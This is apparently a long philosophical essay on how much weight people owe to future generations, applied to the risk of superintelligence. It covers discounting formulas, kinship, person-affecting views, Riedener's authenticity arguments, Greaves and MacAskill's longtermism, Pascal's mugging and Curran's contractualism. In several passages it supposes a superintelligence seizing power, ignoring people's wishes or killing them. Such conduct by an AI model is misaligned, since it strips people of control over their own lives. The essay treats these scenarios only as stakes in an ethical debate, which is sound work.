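People also underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but people intuitively expect a much smaller figure, even when they are well educated and know about this bias. A story in which AI speeds up AI research can therefore feel unrealistic because it moves so fast. The bias is a reason not to judge such a story by how odd it feels, but it isn't evidence about whether AI progress will keep doubling.

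The last barrier is that people engage more readily with things they can relate to. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know of one only from films. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made many viewers worry about nuclear war although none had lived through a full nuclear war. They answer that many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities.

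They also tested eighteen short messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk ranked last among the six themes.

That is useful to a campaigner, and the researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, but it is weaker evidence for the barriers. The test doesn't distinguish between people who rank extinction last because they find it too frightening to think about, because they think it unlikely, or because they can't see what signing a petition would do about it. People may also rank extinction last of six and still care about it. In polls the following year, most Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

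*It's Only a Matter of Time* reports experiments in which thinking about death reversed people's usual tendency to give less to future people than to present ones. The researchers suggest that thinking about death makes people want to have a lasting impact on others. A warning that later generations may lose control of their lives might therefore have the same effect, but a warning about extinction might not, because extinction would leave nobody to have an impact on.

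### "Our feelings lie to us"

In *On caring*, Nate Soares argues roughly that people should stop relying on their feelings of concern, because those feelings respond so poorly to distance and numbers. Soares compares his own sense of concern to a gauge, a "care-o-meter", built for a community of about 150 people. It reads about the same for saving one life as for saving the world, because it can't go any higher.

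In his example, a fundraiser asks a student called Daniel to help save birds after an oil spill. Daniel imagines one oiled bird at his feet and decides that he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to do so. The spill has oiled many thousands of birds. When he multiplies, he finds to his horror that saving them all is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him, and he hasn't yet considered war, hunger or the future of humanity.

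Once Daniel takes all those other problems equally seriously, he can no longer justify spending even $3 on a bird, because the money could do more elsewhere. Soares concludes that people who do a great deal of good don't have stronger feelings than everyone else, but have learned not to let their feelings set their priorities, much as a brave person acts in spite of fear.

Soares still relies on feeling, since the $3 came from Daniel's feelings about one bird. He can reply that feelings are reliable when the numbers are small. But a price that is right for one bird need not be right for all of them, because the last thousand dollars Daniel gives up would matter more to him than the first. The total is therefore a better measure of how bad the spill is than of how much Daniel owes.

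*On 'On Caring'*, a blogger's reply to Soares's essay *On Caring*, rejects several of the intuitions behind it. Soares calls any death tragic whatever its cause, but the blogger finds a child's death from a preventable disease far more tragic than that of an eighty-year-old who dies peacefully in her sleep. The blogger has no strong feelings about people who may never exist and, other things being equal, doesn't mind whether the world contains 800 million people or 80 billion. The blogger also argues that other pursuits, such as mathematics, novels and travel, could each take up any amount of time too, so someone with several goals may reasonably give to charity only now and then.

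These objections differ in strength. The point about the two deaths means that Daniel should weigh cases before he multiplies, which he can do. A person's other goals limit how much they are morally required to do, but they don't make distant suffering any smaller. The indifference to population size is about how many people there should be. Someone could share it completely and still think that, if 80 billion people are going to live under a superintelligence, it matters how each of them fares.

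The blogger is also uneasy that Soares dwells on suffering and says little about happiness. Smith made the same complaint about the "whining and melancholy moralists" of his day, who thought nobody should enjoy good fortune while others were miserable. He estimated that for every person in misery, twenty were prosperous or at least getting by, and he thought constant sorrow for strangers did them no good and was unpleasant for everyone else. Smith could have accepted Daniel's arithmetic, which is a way of correcting for distance, and still advised him not to feel horrified.

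### When is fading concern a mistake?

Soares's view depends on an argument that many people make about remote suffering, usually without setting out the steps:

1. Concern for remote people fades because of some feature, such as how hard they are to picture.
2. That feature makes no difference to how much we should be concerned.
3. So the fading is an error, and people should correct for it.

This is a debunking argument, which challenges an attitude by explaining where it comes from. Its conclusion is a little too strong. A woman who chooses her doctor by the colour of the surgery door has a bad reason, but she may still have found a good doctor. Likewise, if the parent's concern fades for a bad reason, her lack of concern is no evidence that remote people matter less, but she could have another, better reason to give them less weight.

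The argument also applies more to judgements and choices than to feelings. The parent would be wrong to conclude that the people of 2126 are unimportant because she feels little for them, but the weak feeling is not itself a mistake, just as Smith made no mistake when the mountains looked small to him.

Whether weaker concern is a bias depends on which feature of the situation weakens it, and vividness is the easiest feature to dismiss. If a child falls downstairs, the fall hurts her just as much whether her mother hears it or is wearing headphones. Concern that weakens only because a harm is less vivid is therefore biased. Vividness can also exaggerate concern. Imagining an army of robots for thirty seconds would make it more frightening but no more likely, so someone who adjusts for how little statistics move them should also adjust for how strongly films do.

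A similar conclusion applies to the way feelings level off as numbers grow. The ten-thousandth death in a flood is as real as the first, and if a minister has no sympathy left by then, that reflects the limits of sympathy rather than a difference in the deaths. This doesn't show that ten thousand deaths are exactly ten thousand times as bad as one, which would take a separate argument for adding up harms across people.

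Greater concern for people close to us is much harder to dismiss as a bias when it comes from our relationship to them. The parent worries more about her daughter's reading than about a stranger's, plainly because the girl is her daughter. If that were irrelevant, she ought to correct for it and care equally about both. Smith emphasized impartiality, but even he thought that a man who felt no more at the death of his own son than at the death of someone else's would seem a bad father. Philosophers dispute how far such ties justify caring less about people in the future, but a psychological explanation alone doesn't show that they provide no justification.

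Close ties may not justify everything. Smith held that nobody may injure another person for his own benefit, even if he would gain much more than the other would lose. A parent injures nobody by buying shoes for her own daughter first. But if she took the superintelligence's bargain that favours the living and binds every later generation, she would be helping her daughter by making other people worse off, and her love for the girl is a weaker excuse for that.

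Influence also matters, but mainly to what a person should do. "To what purpose should we trouble ourselves about the world in the moon?" Smith asked, and he thought nature had wisely made people care little about those they can neither help nor harm. The European in his story can do nothing about an earthquake that has already happened, but his conscience troubles him once he can save his finger by sacrificing those lives. So the parent is right to spend less effort where she has less influence, but she can't infer that people beyond her influence are unimportant, and she should check that they really are beyond it. If present governments and companies are deciding whether to build something that will rule the people of 2126, those people are within our influence. The parent's own share in that decision is tiny, so she has reason to do little by herself, but that is not a good reason for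 a government to do little.

It is also reasonable to care less about a 30% chance of sparing people some harm than about a certainty of sparing them, because the expected benefit is smaller. It would be a mistake to treat 30% as zero, or to discount the outcome twice, once for the odds and again because it feels unreal.

This makes the donation experiment hard to read as evidence of bias. Coleman and DeSteno told both groups that even small gifts would make a very big impact, and they attribute the 6% drop to weaker empathy, based on a statistical analysis. But donors could reasonably have doubted that a gift made today would help anyone in 200 years. Anyone who thought a gift was even a tenth less likely to help people then than now had a reason to cut it by more than 6%.

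The ankle experiment has fewer confounding factors. In both versions, Mary is a stranger whom participants can't help, and the story presents her accident as a fact. Participants also expected her to be in about the same pain in both. Relationship, influence and certainty therefore explain little of the difference in distress, unless some participants doubted a story set in 2047. The remaining explanations are the date itself and how easily participants could picture Mary, and the ease of picturing her is no reason to care less.

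## May we care less about people because they live far in the future?

Mary's broken ankle upset people slightly less when the story was set in 2047. If the date itself caused part of that difference, was it a good reason to feel less? Economists who assess long-term projects often calculate as if it were, by building in a pure time preference. A simple formula for it is

weight = (1 − d)^t

where d is the share of its weight that a benefit loses each year and t is the number of years until it arrives. At 1% a year, a benefit ten years away has a weight of 0.99^10, or about 90% of what it would have today. After 100 years it has about 37%, so preventing a broken ankle in 2126 would count for little more than a third as much as preventing one now.

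| Discount per year | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 22% | 0.05% |

Over very long periods, even the lowest of these rates gives future people's interests almost no weight. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener calculates that at 0.01% a year, our interests would matter more than 10^43 times as much as those of people a million years from now. At 1% a year, one life today outweighs a billion lives about 2,060 years from now.

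Economists usually combine pure time preference with another reason to discount. The standard formula, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which to discount future consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Only δ represents pure time preference. If people in 2126 are much richer than the parent, an extra dollar will do more for her than for them even if δ is zero.

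In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen describes how much can depend on 𝛿, the rate at which future welfare is discounted. In a well-known dispute over climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus set 𝛿 at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to account for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive. A benefit a century away gets about four times as much weight at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

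### Can a date matter by itself?

Most moral philosophers side with Stern. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that Ramsey may not have meant it. He wrote elsewhere that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing".

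Parfit concluded that economists' good reasons for discounting future benefits don't depend on time itself. If a benefit may never arrive, we should discount it by the chance that it won't. If most future people will be rich, we have less reason to give money to the rich ones. But some future people may be as poor as anyone today, and it would be wrong to discount their wellbeing because their contemporaries are rich.

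To separate time from everything that usually comes with it, Riedener imagines that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anybody noticing. Your partner's birthday is tomorrow. If importance fell by 1% a year, the delay would cut the importance of buying a present to about 1/23,000 of what it would otherwise be, but you plainly have as much reason to buy it as ever.

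A few philosophers still defend caring less about people because they live further in the future. In *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should stop the first.

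Lloyd also discusses a 2003 survey in which the typical respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies a discount of about 1.2% a year. But 64% of respondents said that a death in 100 years is as bad as a death next year. Lloyd thinks people can consistently hold both views, because two deaths can be equally bad while our duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. In his view, the duty is stronger because people who live close together in time can still affect most of the same events, and this shared burden creates a weak special tie between them.

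Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that such a burden could create a tie, and suggest a different reason to favour the present. Imagine miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can cross only from the first to the second. Miners in the second shaft can get help from both groups, but those in the first must rely on each other, so if you are in the first shaft, you have more reason to help the people beside you. Similarly, only people alive now can help those in trouble now, whereas people in 2100 can also get help from everyone who lives in between.

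We can sensibly leave many future problems to later generations, but not permanent disempowerment, because nobody born afterwards could undo it. The people of 2100 would depend entirely on us to prevent it.

Even Lloyd rejects the formula. He thinks we have a general duty to save anyone, so the weight of future lives has to level off above zero, and no delay could make one life today more important than a billion later ones. A discount that levels off can make people's preferences change predictably. The woman in the bunker might prefer to prevent the larger of two distant disasters, knowing that she will prefer to prevent the smaller one once it is close. Lloyd accepts this. He compares her to a man who endows a museum for his wife's archaeology and later, as a widower, marries a cancer researcher. His strongest obligations change, so he has reason to spend the money differently.

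Someone who insists on 1% a year would still have little reason to ignore a superintelligence that arrives soon. If humanity lasted indefinitely, with a steady population and equally good lives, its whole future would add up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 years at full weight

Counting from 2026, about 96% of that total would come after 2030 and 79% after 2050. An AI that took power in either year would control most of what even this person cares about. Beard and Kaczmarek similarly conclude that time preference weakens the case for making the remote future slightly better much more than it weakens the case for ensuring that there is a future.

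### Family, gratitude and shared patterns

Nothing happens while the universe is frozen, but in ordinary centuries people die, families branch out and ways of life change. Any of these changes might be a reason to care less about people who live far in the future, even though the date itself is not.

Mogensen says he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, a parent may care more about her children than about her grandchildren, and more about her grandchildren than about later descendants. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". It is a form of partiality, so it avoids the objection that a person's date of birth can't make them less deserving.

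Parfit objected that family ties are irrelevant when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that diverting a runaway trolley to save five people seems much worse if it would hit your own child than if it would hit a stranger. He is right that kinship matters here, but it only gives us an extra reason not to harm our relatives.

Parfit also thought kinship couldn't support a constant discount, and Mogensen agrees. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. The addition shrinks as the relationship gets more distant, but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant can't count for less than a stranger alive today. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a benefit 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of the same benefit today. A parent could justify that weight by kinship only if she valued a benefit to one of her own family more than the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which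 Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests the weight should never drop below about 1/500.

That is roughly the limit of what the parent may do, and Mogensen thinks morality requires much less partiality than it permits. The parent would be open to criticism if she cared no more about her daughter than about a stranger's child, but she may buy her daughter a cheap birthday present and give the money she saves to charity.

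Kinship also gives an individual no reason to care less about other people's descendants in 2226 than about other people's descendants today, since both are strangers to her. Mogensen therefore considers decisions that the whole world makes together, such as how to handle risks from AI. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can jointly save only two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both women. Neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone now alive, taken together, may have more reason to care about the next generation than about the tenth.

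This restores a discount on future people in general, but it doesn't make the discount steeper. If we discovered humans on another planet, they would be strangers to all of us, but they would still matter. Mogensen sees no reason to value our remote descendants less than those strangers, and he accepts that present people may have to make great sacrifices for the future.

Riedener makes the same objection to other ties. People alive today have grown our food and sewn our clothes, we have harmed some of them, and countries can be something like friends. Gratitude, compensation and friendship may all be reasons to do more for the living. But if the parent met someone who had never helped her, whom she had never harmed and who wasn't her friend, she would still owe that person considerable concern. So the lack of these ties can't justify caring less about future people than about a present stranger.

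Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, replaces time with connectedness. An agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how connected each of them is to the agent:

value = sum of (connectedness × wellbeing)

Connectedness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the agent's pattern, such as memories and character, someone else carries. If many others carry the same piece, its contribution to connectedness is divided among them. The parent's knowledge of English would connect her only slightly to other English speakers, while a story that only she and two relatives know would connect her more strongly to them. Information degrades as it passes from one carrier to the next, so connectedness tends to fade with time and Hendrycks needs no separate discount rate. He develops the equation mainly for AIs, which can exist in many copies, and argues that it suits humans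 too.

Philosophers have debated a similar idea about a person's own future for longer. Parfit considered whether we may care less about our later selves as our psychological links with them weaken. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of this argument justifies only a kind of discounting that others could exploit. Riedener objects that strangers matter, and your future self is always at least as connected to you as a stranger is.

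Hendrycks's equation can avoid that objection because it doesn't start from a basic concern owed to everyone, so distant people can count for less than present strangers if they share even less with us. But a stranger in pain today would also count for very little if he had almost nothing in common with the parent, and a great-granddaughter who knew the family story might count for more. The equation gives less weight to unfamiliar people in every century, so it doesn't single out the future.

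### People nobody has conceived yet

What we do now will affect which people will exist in the future. So far, we have discussed our ties to future people as if their identities were already settled.

Suppose a government can develop superintelligence quickly or cautiously. The quick policy makes everyone now alive slightly better off, but from 2200 an AI will run everything, and people will lead pleasant lives that they have no power to change. The cautious policy keeps people in charge. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceived a month later would have a different child, and such differences would spread over the generations. By 2200, the two policies would have produced entirely different populations.

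A woman living under the AI in 2200 therefore can't complain that the quick policy made her worse off. Without it she would never have existed, and she is glad to be alive. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It challenges person-affecting views, which hold that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On a strict version of such a view, the quick policy benefits some people and harms no one.

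Most people find that hard to believe. One way to avoid this conclusion is to compare how well people fare under each policy, whoever they turn out to be. This kind of concern is ordinary. A couple trying for a baby will lock away the bleach without knowing which child they will have. But giving up person-affecting views completely raises another problem. If only total wellbeing matters, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion".

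On the strictest person-affecting view, benefits to anyone who doesn't exist yet don't matter. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone with this view should discount future benefits at the rate at which people die, which was about 0.8% a year in 2021. That rate is too low over long periods, because a benefit 120 years away would keep 38% of its weight even though practically everyone now alive will be dead by then.

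Milder versions give possible people some weight, but less than existing people. The economist Partha Dasgupta supports this with a choice between saving someone who would live another fifty happy years and letting them die and creating someone new who would live fifty equally happy years. Many people think we should save the person who already exists. But this example is about whether to create someone, and the parent may be more worried about how people will live if they are born anyway.

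These views make the most difference to how we judge extinction. If nobody is born after 2040, then on a strict person-affecting view, only the deaths of people who were alive count, because nobody else exists to miss out. The views make less difference to how we judge miserable lives, because many people who see no reason to create happy people still think it wrong to create someone who would suffer so badly that she would be better off never having lived. These people could strongly oppose a superintelligence that would produce such lives in the year 3000.

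Person-affecting views distinguish people who exist from people not yet conceived, no matter how soon those people might be born. The grandchild the parent may have in 2054 is therefore in the same group as everyone in the year 3000. Anyone who uses the strictest of these views to dismiss the people of 2200 must also dismiss babies who will be conceived next year.

### The reluctant Zen teacher

Riedener offers two reasons to care less about far-future people than about present strangers. Both assume an objective list theory of welfare, on which a good life consists at least partly of things such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and not only of pleasure or getting what one wants. They also assume that far-future lives will be radically different from ours, in ways we can't foresee and can influence only very indirectly. He imagines people who enjoy moving magnets as we enjoy music,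 or who merge with one another as the highest form of friendship.

His argument from authenticity begins with Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She took it up through a former partner. One day she admits to herself that she finds meditation tedious, has never felt the clarity of mind she praises to her students and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She feels at home only in her modern dance classes. Something is wrong with Leah's life even if her students benefit, because she has built it around a value she doesn't appreciate.

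On Riedener's account, appreciating something takes more than acting in its favour. You also have to respond to what makes it good. Someone who has lost her sense of taste can compliment the cook on a pumpkin soup, but she can't appreciate that it is delicious. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Caring about people's welfare means caring about the things that make their lives good.
2. We don't know what will make far-future lives good, so we can't appreciate those things.
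3. Acting for the sake of a value we don't appreciate is inauthentic.
4. Inauthenticity counts against an action, or weakens our reasons for it.
5. So, other things being equal, we have less reason to promote the welfare of far-future people than that of our contemporaries.

We could still want future people to do well, whatever that involves. Riedener allows that this gives us some reason to act, but he thinks it makes the inauthenticity worse. Wanting this is like celebrating a great work without knowing whether it is a book, a painting or an orphanage. When the parent gives to a charity today, she also doesn't know exactly whom she will help, but she knows the sort of thing they will gain.

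Riedener thinks a person can't care about far-future art simply as art. If you find Schoenberg's music unnerving but promote it because you love Frida Kahlo's paintings and both are art, you are still promoting something you don't appreciate.

The argument is weaker when applied to harms. Riedener concedes that if pleasure were all that made a life good, we could care authentically about pleasure in any century. An objective list can also include things that are bad for people, and pain, loneliness and captivity are easier to recognise than the joys of magnet music. If a superintelligence were going to keep people in misery in the year 12,000, the parent could sincerely object. Riedener could answer that such different people might not suffer from the same things. But that is a reason to be uncertain about their suffering, and the parent can still appreciate what would be bad about it if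 it happened.

### The sperm donor's claim

His argument from meaning compares two parents. Egan donates sperm in Buenos Aires, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani. Djamila raises her alone, encouraging her accordion playing and helping her through crises with friends. When Imani is fifty, she finds Egan. He is delighted and declares that her good life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's.

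This seems wrong, and Riedener tries to work out why. Imani's life is a consequence of what both parents did, so good consequences alone can't explain the difference. Expected consequences can't explain it either, since Egan might have had excellent data on how the clinic's children turn out. Djamila did more to shape Imani's life, but that isn't quite the explanation. Suppose Egan once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, and once sacked an employee who went on to give her the job of her life. He would have shaped her life deeply too, but only by accident.

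Riedener concludes that the good we do adds meaning to our lives to the extent that it expresses who we are, including our values, talents and character. Imani's friendships and her music express Djamila's care, while Egan is more like a patron who pays a sculptor. If the parent gave money to AI safety and so helped bring about a marvellous life a million years from now, hardly anything about that life would express her, because countless other causes would have shaped it in between. Saying that it gave her own life meaning would seem as odd as saying that our enjoyment of classical music gives meaning to the life of some Neanderthal ancestor.

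Riedener argues that morality can't demand that we entirely ignore how much meaning we find in helping particular people. Letting this guide whom we help may seem self-indulgent, but he replies that the motive need not be selfish. His example is Kaya, a gifted Eritrean politician who wants to improve her country's schools. She could do slightly more good by working as a consultant and donating her salary to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms, but she has no connection with China and dislikes consulting. If she stays in politics, she may do it for Eritrea's schoolgirls and not for herself, and we might well admire her.

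A tougher objection is that Kaya's example involves only slightly more good, whereas the far future might contain trillions of people. Riedener accepts that if each present person counted for some fixed number of future people, a large enough future would always take priority. He argues instead that present people sometimes take priority whatever the numbers, and that we should judge this over whole lives. A life can be authentic and meaningful if it includes some work for the far future, but not if every job, vote and promise serves that future, and he thinks nobody has most reason to live like that.

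Riedener also considers the reply that few things could be more meaningful than protecting humanity's future. He sees some truth in this and accepts that the flourishing of our species may be a goal we can appreciate. Scheffler's idea that much of what we do depends on there being people after us is another such reason to care about the future. Neither reason relies on adding up the welfare of individuals, which is the only reasoning Riedener attacks. But he thinks that once we stop doing this, the far future no longer looks important enough to override everything else.

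These replies support a modest conclusion. Riedener believes we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. He thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety and should also help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' sake, even if that isn't best in the very long run.

### How far away is "far"?

Riedener uses "contemporaries" to mean people alive now or in roughly the next couple of hundred years. His far-future people live ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now. The parent's great-grandchildren are therefore contemporaries, and so is everyone alive in 2126, when the far future begins by Greaves and MacAskill's definition. If a superintelligence takes power in 2030 or 2050, the first people to live under it will be contemporaries, whom Riedener wants us to put first.

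His arguments, though, depend on strangeness and indirect influence, and only loosely on dates. A superintelligence could change daily life so quickly that people in 2100 would be as unfamiliar to us as he expects people in the year 12,000 to be. The parent might then find it hard to appreciate what made their lives good, even if some of them were her grandchildren. She would still understand what they had lost if the AI killed them or ignored everything they asked for.

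Superintelligence could also make our influence on the far future much more direct. Riedener assumes that thousands of years of other causes will swamp the effects of anything we do. But suppose a company trains a superintelligence to follow certain values, and it then governs by them for ten thousand years. The company's engineers would be more like Djamila than like Egan, who had no part in Imani's upbringing. If they were careless, their carelessness would still affect people in the year 12,000.

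## Do enormous numbers make this future everyone's first duty?

If a superintelligence ruled for ten thousand years and ten billion people were born each century, a trillion people would live under it, more than a hundred times as many as are alive today. Strong longtermists think that numbers like this, and much larger ones, should settle what we do now. Greaves and MacAskill argue first about value and then about duty. Simplified, their case runs as follows:

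1. Averaging over the possible futures, an enormous number of people are still to come.
2. Some things we can do now would change how those people fare, and the change would last.
3. To value an option, we should multiply each possible benefit by its probability and add up the results for everyone affected.
4. So the options that are best for the far future do much more good than anything we can do for the near future.
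5. When this much is at stake, we ought to choose one of the best options, provided that it breaks no serious moral rule and costs us comparatively little.
6. So, in our most important decisions, we ought to choose what is best for the far future, or close to it.

A standard illustration uses 10^24 future people, a million billion billion. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting all of them:

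10^24 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10^15 people affected in expectation

That is about 125,000 times the number of people now alive, so nothing we could do for the living alone would compete with it.

Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people. They count any descendants who matter as much as we do, including conscious machines. The average is so high because even a small chance of a gigantic future contributes more to it than all other possibilities combined. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32 people. Greaves and MacAskill know that many readers will distrust this, so they repeat the calculation with much smaller numbers. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. The spending would then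 lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

| Future people expected | What could produce that number | Equivalent lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Some chance of settling space or creating conscious machines | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10^14 | Ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years | 100 |

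Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for helping people now is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the lowest estimate, spending on AI safety does 4,000 times better. But nobody has measured the 0.1% or the 1%, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures. They also wrote in 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. They say their argument depends on this neglect, and an extra billion dollars may achieve less now.

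Greaves and MacAskill's argument is stronger for superintelligence than for asteroids. Person-affecting views weaken the case for preventing extinction, but a superintelligence might govern a huge population whatever we do, and our actions would then affect how well those people live. The argument still requires a rate of pure time preference at or near zero, and they accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat it.

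### The mugger's offer

In a short story by Bostrom called "Pascal's Mugging", a man who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He promises to come back the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, but can't be certain that he is lying. The mugger keeps raising his offer until the promised reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he will deliver it, is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

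The parent might feel that longtermists are treating her the same way. If she gave $5 a month to AI safety, and her money had a proportional share of the effect in the table, a year's donations would reduce the danger by about one in 1.7 trillion. On the main estimate, that is equivalent to saving 600 billion lives. Yet her $60 would almost certainly make no difference, and it could instead buy her daughter several books.

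Unlike the mugger, who invents his reward and can increase it whenever he likes, Greaves and MacAskill give reasons for their numbers. The danger need not be improbable either. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI in the surveys they cite was 5%, though a single donor can reduce it only by a tiny amount. They point out that the one-in-100,000 reduction a whole society could achieve is larger than the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet on such a ride. They concede that the case is less clear for individuals, since a $10,000 donation would reduce the danger by one in ten billion, and they doubt that people base everyday decisions on such small chances.

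The obvious response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this conflicts with other plausible judgments. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 seems better, and a 98.01% chance of saving 100,000 seems better still. Each step multiplies the number of people by 10 and the probability by 0.99. After about 2,750 steps, you would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and you would almost certainly save nobody. If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends with something better than the starting point, then the last gamble is better than saving the 1,000.

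You can avoid that conclusion by rejecting one of the steps, however many lives it adds and however little it reduces the chance of success. But Greaves and MacAskill report a proof by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that theories that reject such a step have other strange implications, such as extreme aversion to risk. You could also deny that a series of improvements makes the last gamble better than the first, but then you might prefer each gamble to the one before and still prefer the first to the last.

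A cut-off also causes a practical problem. Together, 100,000 donors with $10,000 each could provide the $1 billion. But if each donor ignores any chance below one in a million, none of them gives, even though the group would have paid for a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk. The parent could therefore keep her $60 and still vote for a government that spends taxes on the problem.

Every known theory of how to treat tiny probabilities has some implication that is hard to accept. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively favor expected value even when probabilities are tiny, but they call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. It would be odd for someone to have a duty to give away her savings because of a calculation when its defenders are this unsure about the rule behind it.

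### A hundred million small complaints

Calculating expected value also requires aggregation, which means adding up small benefits to many people. Many resist this when the benefits are trivial. If you could either spare a hundred people a headache or save one person's life, you should save the life, and it isn't clear that any number of headaches would change that.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Emma Curran examines longtermism using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Under this theory, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them, and we must compare their objections one at a time. A hundred people with headaches therefore can't add up their complaints to outweigh that of one person who would die.

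Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would remove. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can afford either the pills for everyone at risk or Arthur's treatment, but not both. The pills would save 5,000 people on average, but each person who takes one gains only a one-in-20,000 chance of avoiding death. If we compare complaints individually, Arthur's is the strongest, so we should treat him.

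The effect of spreading a benefit is easy to see if we keep the expected number of lives saved at 5,000:

| People who share the benefit | Fall in each person's risk of death | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | From 100% to 0% | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | From 5% to 0% | 5,000 |
| 100 million | From 0.005% to 0% | 5,000 |

The same applies to the one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10^24 people, because each of them gains only that small chance. Doubling the number of people in the future would double the expected benefit, but it wouldn't make anyone's complaint stronger.

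When the risks are independent, some people will almost certainly fall ill. Curran accepts that a contractualist can then say that 5,000 real people will die without the pills, and that each has as strong a complaint as Arthur, even if we don't know their names. But an AI catastrophe would strike everybody or nobody. If all 100 million people share a single 0.005% risk, there is no possible outcome in which 5,000 die, so we have to discount every complaint heavily.

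This argument also seems to count against ordinary disaster precautions. Curran describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government could protect the city or pay to cure one dying man in another city. Most of us think it should protect the city, but her argument appears to favour curing the man. She replies that governments run many such programmes, and that over time some of them will almost certainly save lives. Engineers also know that good building design works in an earthquake, even if they don't know when one will come. By contrast, we don't know whether our efforts to influence the far future will work at all.

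Curran admits that this reply has gaps. Unless contractualists let strong complaints add up, it would still favour saving one man from certain death over a programme with a 70% chance of saving a city. She also grants that ruling out most help for the far future may be too much to accept. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar objection with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His service would barely have changed any particular person's prospects, but he may well have had a duty to serve. However, they concede that he didn't have to let identified people die to serve.

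Curran's objection is that each person benefits too little, and it applies whenever those people live. If a superintelligence might kill everyone in 2030, the $1 billion programme would reduce the daughter's risk by one in 100,000, the same as for someone born later. A contractualist who ignores the later person's complaint must also ignore hers, and must reject Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for protecting people alive today. But if a treaty could reduce the danger by five percentage points, each person would have a serious complaint against a government that refused to sign it. How much contractualists should worry about superintelligence therefore depends on how much we can reduce the risk.

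### Which way is better?

We need to know which actions will make the future better, not just that we can influence it. A trip to the shops may change whom somebody meets, and so which people exist centuries later, but nobody can tell whether the results will be good. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these unpredictable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we compare two options. They think AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to assume the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

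A harder case is someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering that science could matter more. We may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it is still rational to act on our best estimates, as long as we leave room for possibilities we haven't thought of. That is fair, but the medieval longtermist could have used the same argument to justify converting people by force.

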